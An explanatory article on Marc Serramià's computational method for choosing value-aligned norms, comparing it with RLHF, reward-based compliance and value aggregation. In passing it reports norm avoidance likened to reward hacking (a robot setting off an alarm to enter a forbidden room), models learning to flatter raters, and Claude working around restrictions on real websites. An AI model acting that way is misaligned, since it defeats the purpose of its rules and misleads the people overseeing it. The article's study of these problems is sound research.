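# Marc Serramià's norm-based approach to value alignment and its place in the alignment debate

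## How Serramià's method chooses norms that fit a society's values

Marc Serramià is a computer scientist who studies how to compute which set of rules best fits a society's moral values. The society may consist of people, software agents (programs that act on their own in a shared setting), or both. His work belongs to research on value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, and more closely to the study of normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of agents acting under common rules. He approaches alignment indirectly, by looking for good rules for the whole society, reasoning that agents who follow value-aligned rules will act in value-aligned ways. Any guarantee of aligned behavior therefore holds only to the extent that agents follow the rules.

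Serramià studied mathematics at the University of Barcelona and completed his doctorate there in 2021, jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish National Research Council (IIIA-CSIC). In his thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection* (2021), signed Marc Serramia Amoros, he credits the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge with first thinking of the problem. According to City, University of London, he was a research associate at King's College London from January 2022 and became a lecturer in computer science at City in September 2023. By 2025 he was back in Barcelona at IIIA-CSIC, the affiliation given for him in Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso's *Finding Our Moral Values*. The institute's *Multiagent Systems* page now lists him as a contract researcher.

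### What the policymaker supplies

In this work, a norm is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action in a given situation, such as "Anyone who finds litter in their way must clean it up." A norm system is the set of norms in force in a society. A moral value is a standard, such as fairness or safety, for judging actions as good or bad. A value system is a set of moral values ranked by importance, with ties allowed.

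The fullest version of the method appears in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023). It is meant for a policymaker or the designer of a multi-agent system, who decides which norms everyone else will live under, rather than for an individual agent deciding how to act. Serramia and colleagues assume that the policymaker has a list of candidate norms and already knows the society's value system. They concede that when norms grow out of the agents' own habits and nobody picks them, the method can measure how well those norms fit the society's values but cannot be used to choose them.

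Each candidate norm should be acceptable on its own, but some norms should not be combined. Two norms conflict when a society cannot have both, as when one permits an action and the other prohibits it. One norm generalises another when it covers everything the other covers and more, so having both is redundant. The method considers only "sound" norm systems, in which no norm conflicts with or generalises another.

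### From judgements of actions to a score

Earlier computational work mostly treated values as mere labels with a preference order. Serramia Amoros objects that this omits a long-standing view in ethics, that values are standards for judging actions. The 2023 paper therefore gives each value content through a pair of value judgement functions. For a value $v$ and an action $a$, $\alpha_v^+(a)$ measures how good it is to do the action and $\alpha_v^-(a)$ measures how good it is not to do it. Both range from −1 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy).

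In the thesis, Serramià justifies scoring inaction separately with the example of an agent who comes upon an accident with injured people and does nothing. If values applied only to performed actions, there would be nothing to score, even though the agent's inaction clearly goes against the value of solidarity.

The product of the two numbers may not be positive, which means that doing and skipping an action cannot both be praiseworthy, or both be blameworthy, with respect to the same value. This condition applies to each action separately, so a single value can still produce dilemmas. For example, skipping either of two rescues may be blameworthy even when there is time for only one.

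The next step carries these scores over from actions to norms. A promotion function says how far a norm promotes or demotes a value, again from −1 to 1. Serramia and colleagues first list what any such function must respect. If an action is neutral for a value, so are all norms about it; if the action is praiseworthy, obliging or permitting it may not demote the value and prohibiting it may not promote it; for blameworthy actions the signs flip, and obliging such an action must be at least as bad as permitting it. Many functions would pass. They propose a linear one:

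$$
\pi(v,n)=\begin{cases}
\dfrac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ obliges } a\\[2ex]
\epsilon\cdot\dfrac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ permits } a\\[2ex]
\dfrac{\alpha_v^-(a)-\alpha_v^+(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ prohibits } a
\end{cases}
$$

If an action is wholly praiseworthy to do and wholly blameworthy to skip, an obligation to do it promotes the value by the full 1. If skipping it is neutral, the same obligation promotes the value by only 0.5, which fits the common view that there is a weaker case for requiring a good deed that nobody owes. A prohibition gets the obligation's number with the sign reversed. A permission gets a fraction $\epsilon$ of the obligation's number, and the policymaker sets $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. When $\epsilon$ is close to 1, a permission counts almost as much as an obligation, and when it is 0, a permission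 counts for nothing.

The method also has to turn the ranking of values into numbers. Serramià and colleagues call each value's number its relevance, and they require only that a higher-ranked value get a larger number and that tied values get the same one. In their example, the lowest rank has a relevance of 1, and each higher rank has a relevance one more than the sum of the relevances below it. Four values with no ties would get 1, 2, 4 and 8.

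The alignment score of a norm system $\Omega$ then adds up promotion times relevance, over all its norms and all the values:

$$
\text{score}(\Omega)=\sum_{v\in V} r(v)\sum_{n\in\Omega}\pi(v,n)
$$

The remaining step is to find the sound norm system with the highest score. Each added candidate norm doubles the number of possible systems, so with many candidates the search can't be done by inspection. Serramià and colleagues therefore write it as a binary integer program. Each candidate norm $n_i$ gets a variable $x_i$, which is 1 if the norm is in the system and 0 if it isn't. The program maximises the sum of each $x_i$ times its norm's alignment score. For every pair of norms that conflict, or where one generalises the other, the constraint $x_i + x_j \le 1$ allows at most one of the two into the system. Standard commercial solvers accept problems in this form.

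The problem is NP-hard, so solving time can rise very steeply as the list of norms grows. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, proved this for an earlier version by showing that it includes a known hard graph problem as a special case. They also ran 27,000 generated problems, without values at first, on a desktop processor. Conflicts between norms slowed the solver down, while generalisations sped it up because choosing a general norm rules out all the norms beneath it. The hardest settings took about 7 seconds on average with 1,000 norms and 280 seconds with 5,000. Adding moral values changed the times only modestly. The 2018 problem also considered the cost of norms, so these figures do not transfer exactly to the 2023 version, but computing time seems a minor concern for any list of norms that people would write by hand.

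### The litter example

The 2023 paper's running example is a small game in which agents travel from one point to another and find litter on the way. They can kick it aside or carry it to a bin. Two values matter, civility and timeliness. Civility ranks higher, so it has a relevance of 2 and timeliness has a relevance of 1. The three candidate norms are an obligation to clean up litter that blocks one's way, an obligation to clean up all the litter one sees, and a permission to kick blocking litter aside.

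Cleaning up is praiseworthy for civility, but not cleaning up is neutral, since the litter is not the agent's own. Cleaning up takes time, and cleaning up everything in sight takes more. Kicking the litter is quick but may spill it over someone else's path or hurt that person. With $\epsilon$ set to 1, so that the permission counts in full, the numbers are as follows.

| Norm | Civility: do / skip | Timeliness: do / skip | Promotes civility by | Promotes timeliness by | Alignment score |
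|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean litter in one's way | 0.8 / 0 | −0.5 / 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Must clean all litter seen | 1 / 0 | −1 / 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| May kick litter aside | −1 / 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1 |

The permission to kick conflicts with both obligations, and the wider cleaning duty makes the narrower one redundant. A sound norm system can therefore include at most one of the three, and the solver picks the one with the highest score, the duty to clean up litter in one's way. An empty norm system is also sound and scores 0. The duty to clean up everything scores 0 too, so in this example it is exactly as good as having no norms. The solver never selects a norm with a negative score.

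The result reverses if the ranking does. If timeliness has relevance 2 and civility 1, the permission to kick scores 1 and both duties score below zero. That seems right for an ambulance crew, for example, and the method should respond to a change in ranking this way.

The chosen norms can change even when the ranking of values stays the same and only their relevances change. Suppose timeliness has a relevance of 1 and civility a higher one. If civility's relevance is below 1.25, every norm on the list scores less than zero, so the best system is the empty one. Between 1.25 and 5, the narrow duty scores highest. Above 5, the wide duty does, because its extra 0.1 of civility outweighs its extra half-point of delay. The same ranking can therefore produce three different answers, depending on how it is converted into numbers. Serramià and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal relevance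 function. A policymaker who reports a ranking and leaves the rest to the default formula has, without noticing, taken a position on how much delay to accept for a cleaner street.

### Rankings in place of numbers

Serramià had worried about numbers of this kind well before 2023. In the 2018 version of the method, the policymaker stated directly how much each norm promotes each value. The values were only partially ordered, so some pairs might have no ranking, and the calculation filled these gaps with random numbers. The objective also combined moral values with two other aims, keeping the cost of the norms down and representing as many of the proposed norms as possible.

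That paper's airport border control example shows how sensitive the result is to the degrees to which norms promote or demote values. Free movement ranks above safety, and the reported solutions let everyone cross freely but require either locals or visitors to fill in a form. But by the degrees Serramià and colleagues state, the form demotes free movement more than it promotes safety, so free crossing alone would score higher. The reported solutions follow only if one counts what each norm promotes and ignores what it demotes.

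In *Value-aligned AI*, a short 2021 manuscript on what they had learnt, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar argue against the numerical approach for two reasons. First, degrees of promotion are hard to state and can bias the result. Second, what they call "mediocre norms" do nothing for the most important values but help a little with lesser ones, and enough of them together have a higher total than a norm that serves the value people care about most.

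Suppose one norm fully promotes civility (relevance 2) and doesn't affect timeliness. It conflicts with three mutually compatible norms, each of which fully promotes timeliness (relevance 1) and doesn't affect civility. Addition gives 2 for the single norm and 3 for the other three together, so the three are chosen and civility, the more important value, isn't promoted at all. A lexicographic ordering compares the two norm systems on their best norms first, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses later letters only to break ties. It ranks the single norm higher because only that norm promotes civility.

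Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar had already built a method on this idea in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020). The method draws on Stefano Moretti's work on ranking functions, and he joined them to extend it in a 2021 journal article. The policymaker no longer has to say how much each norm promotes each value, only whether it does. The method then takes two steps.

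The first step turns the ranking of values into a ranking of norms. It adapts lex-cel, a rule that Moretti and two colleagues published in 2019. The rule counts how many top-ranked values each norm promotes, then how many in the next rank, and so on, and compares norms on those counts from the top rank down. A norm that promotes the most important value therefore ranks above one that promotes only the second, third and fourth. The second step turns the ranking of norms into a ranking of norm systems, using a new rule that Serramià calls anti-lex-cel. The system with the better top-ranked norms ranks higher, and lower-ranked norms break ties. The method then chooses the highest-ranked system that is also sound.

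Writing out the whole ranking is impractical for all but short lists, since 20 norms already yield more than a million possible systems. Serramià and his co-authors instead encode the problem as an integer program again, and they prove that it returns the same answer as the ranking would. Neither of the two steps is specific to norms, and the thesis presents them as a general way to choose a set of things when one has preferences only over criteria. For example, a head teacher might have an admissions policy but no ranking of all possible classes.

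The proof of equivalence weakens the complaint against adding, because a program of this kind maximises a weighted sum. If a weighted sum can reproduce the lexicographic answer, the fault in the numerical method lies less in addition than in weights that are not steep enough. In the case above, a relevance of 4 for civility would have let the single norm win by plain addition. When no values tie, the default relevance formula gives each value a larger number than all the values below it put together, so a norm that fully promotes the top value scores above zero whatever it does to the rest. But the formula ignores how many competing norms might be added together. Serramia and colleagues therefore overstate the point a little when they attribute mediocre norms to the nature of utilities. They also argue it only from the structure of the calculation and cite no real decision that went wrong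 this way.

Rankings also have drawbacks. In the yes-or-no version of the litter example, both cleaning duties promote civility and nothing else, so they tie. This version records promotion but not demotion, so it leaves out the time lost in cleaning up everything in sight, which had separated the two duties. The thesis fixes this with a richer variant whose labels mark several degrees of promotion and demotion. The richer variant still follows the dictionary principle, under which one norm that serves the top value beats any number of lesser norms. Whether this is desirable depends on what a ranking of values means. Someone who puts safety above fairness may mean that no gain in fairness could ever justify a loss of safety. More often, people probably mean that safety usually matters more, and would give up a little of it for a great deal of fairness. A lexicographic ordering cannot represent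 this second attitude, though addition can.

It is odd that the 2023 paper uses numbers again after the manuscript's advice against them. The thesis suggests a way to reconcile the two, since it treats the numerical and qualitative methods as tools for different circumstances, depending on whether the policymaker can quantify how norms bear on values. The 2023 version partly answers the first complaint because it calculates degrees of promotion from judgements about actions, which people may find easier to make than judgements about norms. However, it requires more judgements, and the litter example needs twelve numbers where the 2018 version would have needed six. The second complaint still applies because the alignment score is still a sum.

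In their list of limitations, Serramià and colleagues call their 2023 approach "inherently utilitarian". They mention doubts about whether anyone can quantify how good a norm is for a value, and say it is narrow to assume that only promoting and demoting values matters when choosing norms. They do not list mediocre norms as a limitation. They were more guarded about the utilitarian label in the earlier manuscript, where they said the numerical method is not strictly consequentialist. Consequentialist theories judge acts by their outcomes, but the method scores norms by their support for values and does not consider what happens once the norms are in force.

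## Stating norms in advance compared with learning values from human feedback

Serramià's policymaker has to write down candidate norms, judgements of actions and a ranking of values before the solver can start. Most developers of AI systems avoid this work by collecting people's reactions to examples, or records of what people do, and having a computer infer from these what people value.

Learning from human feedback is attractive because few people could write a complete rule for when an assistant should decline a medical question, but most can read two answers and say which is better. Their judgment may also reflect considerations they could not have listed beforehand. A function fitted to thousands of these judgments can then score any new answer, even to a question nobody foresaw. Serramià's policymaker instead scores every action against every value, a task no one could finish for a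 general-purpose assistant.

### How the learning works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of learning values from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs so as to predict those choices, and train the original model by trial and error to produce outputs with high scores. A variant called direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the original model directly on the comparisons.

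Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how choices relate to rewards. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual one, Boltzmann rationality, under which people tend to choose the better option but sometimes slip. For two outputs $A$ and $B$ it gives

$$
P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}}
$$

where $\beta$ stands for how reliably people choose. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. At $\beta = 1$ they pick the better of two outputs about 73% of the time if the rewards differ by one point, and 88% of the time if they differ by two. The fitting works backwards, from how often people chose each output to the rewards that would explain it.

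In their 2023 paper, Serramià and colleagues name a different technique, inverse reinforcement learning, as the learning alternative. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behavior that earns the most under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that observed behavior is optimal for some unknown reward function and looks for a function that would produce it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this problem has no unique answer, because many reward functions explain the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every behavior optimal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper may like apples more, or may care only about completing that exact sequence of purchases,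 and the purchases alone don't show which. Researchers therefore add criteria such as maximum entropy, which favors the explanation that assumes least beyond the data.

### The case for stated norms

People who live under a written norm can read it, dispute it and ask for a different one. Residents who object to the duty to clean up litter in their way can challenge the norm itself, the ranking of civility above timeliness, or the score for the delay. The policymaker can then change that one entry and run the solver again. Anyone can also redo the calculation, value by value, to see why the solver chose the norm. A reward model has no such entry to dispute because its scores depend on many numerical weights, and developers who want to change how it scores usually have to collect new comparisons and retrain it.

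Rodriguez-Soto, Serramià and colleagues gave another reason for stating norms in advance in a 2022 paper. An agent that learns from what people do may pick up their unethical habits. Some norms also have to hold without exception, such as the norm that a robot sent to buy something must never steal it. Watching shoppers would teach the robot only that people usually pay, not that they must.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes developers who use RLHF as relying on revealed preference theory, the economists' idea that one can infer what people value from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference records only that someone ranks one option above another, not why. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health,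 so a system that learns only the ranking has little to guide it when the situation changes.

They also object to representing values as a single number. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good, and a single reward function cannot represent this. Preferences also change over time, sometimes under addictive or oppressive conditions and sometimes because of the AI system itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops this last point, arguing that if the only test is whether a system satisfies expressed preferences, a system that shapes what people want can pass it as well as one that respects them.

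Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards. This is close to Serramià's focus on choosing the right norms. Their model of human decisions also resembles his method. In it, people evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. But their model allows for cases where people can't weigh one value against another. Serramià's 2023 method doesn't, since its ranking must place every value above, below or level with every other. His 2018 version did allow unranked pairs, but the 2023 version drops them because they would require arbitrary assumptions. Stating values explicitly therefore answers the objection that preferences are too thin much better than it answers the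 objection to forcing comparisons between values.

The best reply in defence of RLHF is in the same paper. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward is reasonable in narrow settings, such as grocery shopping, where people readily trade quality against cost. They also observe that raters in RLHF seldom report what they personally want. Developers ask them whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the ratings are evidence about a standard, which is the real target. On this reading, RLHF is still a valid way to measure that standard, and the only mistake is to describe it as learning people's preferences.

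Human feedback may not capture people's values well. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people say they want accuracy and honesty from AI but reward answers that agree with them, so models trained for approval learn to flatter. They also object to the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose as a remedy. They think the deeper problem is that people can hold coherent, sincere preferences that damage their own societies, and a negotiation among such people may endorse those preferences. They would set a minimum standard that no negotiation can weaken, requiring AI to pursue competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The worry about harmful preferences also applies to any method, including Serramià's, that takes a society's values as given.

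### Coverage

The solver can only choose among the candidate norms. If nobody proposed a norm about broken glass, the chosen norm system won't cover it, however high its alignment score. Serramià and colleagues list this dependence on known candidates among the limitations of their method. Recent work suggests that filling such gaps by hand is laborious. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) notes that users of such systems often have to handcraft the norms. Exceptions can be even harder to write, because someone must find both the reasons that suspend a norm and the reasons that bring it back into force. Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that extracts these reasons automatically, using learning to help the people who write the norms.

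*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that training can extend principles to cases not listed in advance. Seven experts spent about a year turning a framework grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and jurisprudence into training data for a language model. The framework set out principles rather than an answer to every question. The experts searched for questions that existing models handled badly, and wrote, edited or approved about 2,800 good answers. On 150 new questions, experts who compared answers blind preferred the model trained on this material in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline model in 14.4%. The team then added about 5,400 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. The model trained on both kinds of data won 28.0% of judgements against 20.9% for the model trained on the written answers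 alone, a gap that could be due to chance.

So the model applied the framework to questions outside its training set, and most of the measurable gain came from worked examples rather than comparisons. However, the assessors were judging as domain experts, so the result is little evidence of how ordinary users would rate the answers. It is also uncertain how far such learning generalizes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect reward models to be reasonable guides within the context that produced the ratings and unreliable outside it. A list of norms is safer in one respect, because a reader can see which cases it covers, whereas a reward model scores every output, whether or not its training data are relevant.

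### Compliance

Choosing a norm does not make an agent follow it. To address this, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramià and colleagues (2022) turn norms and values into rewards, so that an agent learns to comply while it learns its task.

In that paper a moral value consists of a set of norms and a function that scores actions from −1 to 1. The agent already has a reward for its own task, $R_0$. The designer adds two more. The normative reward $R_N$ subtracts 1 for each norm that the agent breaks, either by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something obligatory. The evaluative reward $R_E$ pays the agent for praiseworthy actions in proportion to their score. Actions that are blameworthy but permitted earn nothing and cost nothing. The agent then learns from the combined reward

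$$
R = R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E)
$$

If the ethical weight $w_e$ is too small, the agent does better by neglecting ethics and finishing its task sooner. The paper's algorithm finds the threshold that the weight must exceed. It first computes the policies (complete plans for what to do in each state) that would be optimal for at least one positive weight. It then takes the two with the highest ethical value and solves for the weight above which the agent does better with the more ethical one.

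The test case is a version of the same litter game, with one agent that learns and another nearby whose behavior the designers have fixed. If the learning agent throws the litter aside, it may hit the other one. One norm prohibits hitting the other agent, and using the bin is praiseworthy. Three policies come out of the first step. One ignores ethics, one merely obeys the prohibition, and one uses the bin as civility recommends. Their long-run rewards are discounted, so that later rewards count for less. The civil policy earns 0.59 on the agent's own task and 0.24 on ethics, while the merely obedient one earns 1.43 and 0.12. The civil policy therefore wins when

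$$
0.59 + 0.24\,w_e > 1.43 + 0.12\,w_e
$$

which means when $w_e$ is greater than 7. With a weight just above the threshold, an agent using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, settled on the civil policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramià and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists for any finite environment in which ethical behavior is possible. With that weight, every optimal policy obeys all the norms, acts as praiseworthily as possible, and does as well on the task as those two demands allow. This guarantee is stronger than the norm-selection method's, but it applies only to optimal policies. An agent that is still learning can break norms and incur the penalty, and an agent that never reaches the optimum has no guarantee. The proof also covers only one moral value and one learning agent. For several values at once, the paper points to Serramià's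 earlier work on norm selection as a promising way to handle norms that clash. Keeping each aim as a separate reward has wider uses, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes language models as one of the main areas where researchers have applied the technique to alignment.

A proof of compliance covers the norms as encoded, and an agent may satisfy the encoding while defeating the norms' purpose. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers intended. For example, a robot that must stay out of a room unless an alarm is ringing may learn to set off the alarm if the room contains something it is rewarded for reaching. Alcaraz considers this a problem for research on normative agents in general and tests ways to mitigate it in reinforcement learning.

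### Inspection

Before a norm system takes effect, a reviewer can check completely whether it is sound and whether another sound combination of norms would score higher. But these checks cover only the rules and don't show what the agents will do, except in settings small enough for a proof like the one from 2022.

A reviewer can test a learned system's behavior, which is what matters in the end, but only on a sample of cases. Alcaraz warns that there is no guarantee about what agents trained this way have learned, including which norm they would favor in a conflict. Tests can also mislead. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) discusses a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues of the surveys used to measure which culture's values a language model shares. The surveys failed to meet basic assumptions, such as stable results, and in some cases a model's apparent alignment came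 from the design of the test.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn values in a form that people can read. They count approaches such as Serramià's among those that risk misspecification, where the designer formalizes a value incorrectly. Their algorithms start from a list of named values and use demonstrations and comparisons to learn what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it. This produces a separate reward for each value and a set of weights, which reviewers can examine much as they can Serramià's scores. They tested the algorithms in two simulations, one about firefighting and one about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. Someone still has to name the values, and the results can be wrong even when they are readable, because many rewards fit the same behavior.

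### Written constitutions for language models

Leading AI companies now combine stated values with training. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe in ordinary prose how a model should behave. Developers then have to train the model to behave that way. In a method called Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and developers train it further on the revisions.

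Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call this approach "values-as-text". Its practitioners write values and norms in natural language, without committing to any account of what a value or norm is, and leave the interpretation to the model. The resulting document shares the main political advantage of Serramià's norms, since outsiders can read and argue with it. It also covers more situations than they do, because a model can apply a general instruction to be honest in cases its writers never considered.

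Principles written in prose are less precise than Serramià's norms. Once the policymaker has marked which norms conflict, Serramià's solver avoids selecting them together, but nobody can run that check on paragraphs of prose. When two principles conflict, the weight each gets in a particular answer depends on the model's training, and readers can't look it up. Edelman and colleagues add that vague principles fail in new contexts, so developers have to keep patching them. One of their examples is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They want more structured representations of values, but describe these as still mostly theoretical.

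A written constitution does not ensure compliance either. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

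## Where the ranking of values comes from

Serramià's solver needs a value system before it can recommend norms. An obvious objection is that the hardest moral question is settled before the computation starts, because choosing between two duties to clean up litter is arithmetic once a society has agreed how much civility matters compared with timeliness. Serramià and colleagues largely concede this. They list as a limitation that they "assume we know the value system we want the norms to align with", and they call eliciting value systems an open problem.

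Even if people agree on a ranking of values, the recommended norm can change with the numbers used to represent that ranking, as the litter example showed. People would also have to agree on how to judge each action by each value.

Tzeng and Dignum (2025), who are outside Serramià's group, raise the same objection in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*. They call combining different people's values "a normative and social choice problem, not merely an optimization problem", and ask whose values should have priority and who should decide. They also point out that values change, so a ranking that fits a society now may not fit it later.

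### A value system taken from a survey

The 2023 paper includes one attempt to derive a value system from data. Serramià and colleagues used the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey of citizens' values, to decide whether Sweden, the Czech Republic and Albania should permit or prohibit two actions: adoption by same-sex couples, and divorce when it is justified. They considered two values, religion and permissiveness.

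Serramià and colleagues used three survey questions. One asked how important religion is in the respondent's life, and they used the answers to divide each country into a religious and a non-religious group. The religious group's share of respondents became the relevance of the value religion, and the non-religious group's share became the relevance of permissiveness. The other two questions asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified. They rescaled these answers to run from −1 to 1 and used each group's average as the judgement of the action under that group's value.

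| Country | Religious share | Adoption: religious / non-religious | Divorce: religious / non-religious | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.44 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Czech Republic | 22% | −0.09 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Albania | 72% | −0.64 / −0.58 | −0.33 / −0.18 | −0.62 | −0.29 |

For example, the score for permitting adoption in Sweden is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. A prohibition gets the same score with the sign reversed. The method therefore recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

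The ranking of values has almost no effect on these results, although Serramià and colleagues conclude that the choice of norms is sensitive to the value system. In Sweden both values count in favour of both actions, and in Albania both count against them, so any positive weights would give the same recommendations. The two values also align, barely, on divorce in the Czech Republic. Only the Czech recommendation on adoption depends on the ranking, and religion would need a weight above about 0.57 to reverse it.

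The values themselves turn out to be unnecessary. The survey didn't ask about refraining from adoption or divorce, so Serramia and colleagues gave not doing each action the opposite score to doing it. With permissions counted in full, the promotion formula then returns the group's average answer unchanged. If $s$ is the religious share and $m_R$ and $m_N$ are the two groups' average answers, the score for permitting an action is

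$$
s\,m_R+(1-s)\,m_N
$$

which is simply the average answer of all the respondents. Dividing people by age or eye colour instead of religion would have produced the same scores. The illustration is an opinion poll with an extra step, and it cannot show whether reasoning from values improves on asking people what they think.

It is also doubtful that the group averages measure values at all. In Albania, permissiveness gets a negative score for divorce, although Serramià and colleagues chose permissiveness for its connection with sexual freedom. The score makes sense as the opinion of Albanians who don't find religion important, but little sense as a judgement that follows from permissiveness. Serramià and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and correctly say that the general method does not depend on these assumptions. A better test would need judgements that people made with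 a particular value in mind.

### Majority opinion and minorities

Disapproving of something is different from wanting to ban it. A respondent can doubt that same-sex couples are equally good parents and still think the law should let them adopt. The divorce result is stranger. Albanians' average answer leaned towards "never justified", and the method turned this into a ban on justified divorce, the only kind the norm covers. The method also has no threshold to protect the people affected, so if the Czech average on adoption had been −0.01 instead of 0.07, the solver would have returned a prohibition.

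Whether majority opinion can justify restricting a minority is a much older question than this research. Abia Alonso and colleagues, with Serramià as a co-author, give an argument for each side, though both concern how a city should spend its money. In favour of the majority, they argue that when participation is high and the participants are representative, following the majority turns widely shared priorities into policy without giving small extreme factions too much influence. In favour of the minority, they give the example of replacing stairs with ramps, which will get little support because few residents benefit. The change matters greatly to people with restricted mobility, so they argue that fairness requires giving these residents more influence than their numbers would.

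The argument for ramps seems stronger in the adoption case. A couple barred from adopting loses far more than a disapproving neighbour would lose if the couple could adopt, yet an average counts both opinions equally. The argument for the majority is most convincing when everyone has a similar stake in the outcome, as with a shared budget.

In Serramià's method, the policymaker could protect a minority by adding equality to the value system and ranking it highly, or by leaving bans that violate rights off the list of candidate norms. Both are moral decisions made before the solver runs. Serramià and colleagues already left norms obliging people to adopt or divorce off the list because these did not seem reasonable. Leaving a ban off the list protects a minority more securely than ranking equality highly, because enough opposing opinion could still outweigh equality.

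### Inferring values

Research on value inference tries to supply the missing ranking of values. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three steps. Identification finds which values matter in a context, estimation finds how each person ranks and interprets them, and aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the group.

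All three steps are difficult. General lists of human values are often too abstract for a particular decision, and priorities depend on context. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Liscio and colleagues warn that direct questions about values often get hypothetical answers that don't match behavior. They prefer to infer values from what people do and how they justify it, and to have software agents help people reflect on the results. If a person's estimated value system differed sharply from the group's, the agent would check whether the list lacked a value, whether the agent had misread the person's behavior, or whether the person disputed the aggregation.

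In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues tried the estimation step on a 2020 Dutch survey. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six energy policies for the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân and could explain their choices. Four annotators looked for values in the explanations and agreed on 18. Siebert and colleagues kept the five that came up at least 250 times, including cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, and self-determination.

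When a person's choices and reasons implied different rankings, Siebert and colleagues' methods gave priority to the reasons. This follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Resolving these conflicts improved the estimates, which the researchers compared with human evaluators' judgements. But the procedure also involves moral choices. Dropping 13 of the 18 values simplified the analysis but meant that nobody's ranking could include them.

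### Combining value systems

The first method for the aggregation step came from Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, again with Serramià as a co-author. It looks for the value system closest to everyone's, first combining people's judgements of actions and then their preferences between values. For a single number, such as the weight of one value, it chooses the consensus $x$ that minimises

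$$
U_p=\Big[\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-x|^p\Big]^{1/p}
$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s number and $w_i$ is that person's influence. The parameter $p$, which is at least 1, controls how much large disagreements count.

Suppose nine people give a value a weight of 0.8 and one gives it 0.2, and all have equal influence. With $p=1$, the consensus is the median, 0.8, and the tenth person has no effect. With $p=2$, it is the mean, 0.74. As $p$ goes to infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, and the consensus approaches 0.5, halfway between the two positions. Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p=1$ utilitarian, because it favours the majority, and $p=\infty$ egalitarian, because it minimises the distance to whoever is furthest away. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of that work, shows the same effect on made-up data for 25 people.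 As $p$ rises, the consensus moves from the middle of the main cluster towards a few outliers.

The 2022 paper applied the method to 34 European countries' value systems, built from the same survey questions as before. At $p=\infty$, the weight of religion is 0.58, halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. The other 32 countries don't affect this weight, and neither does any country's population size.

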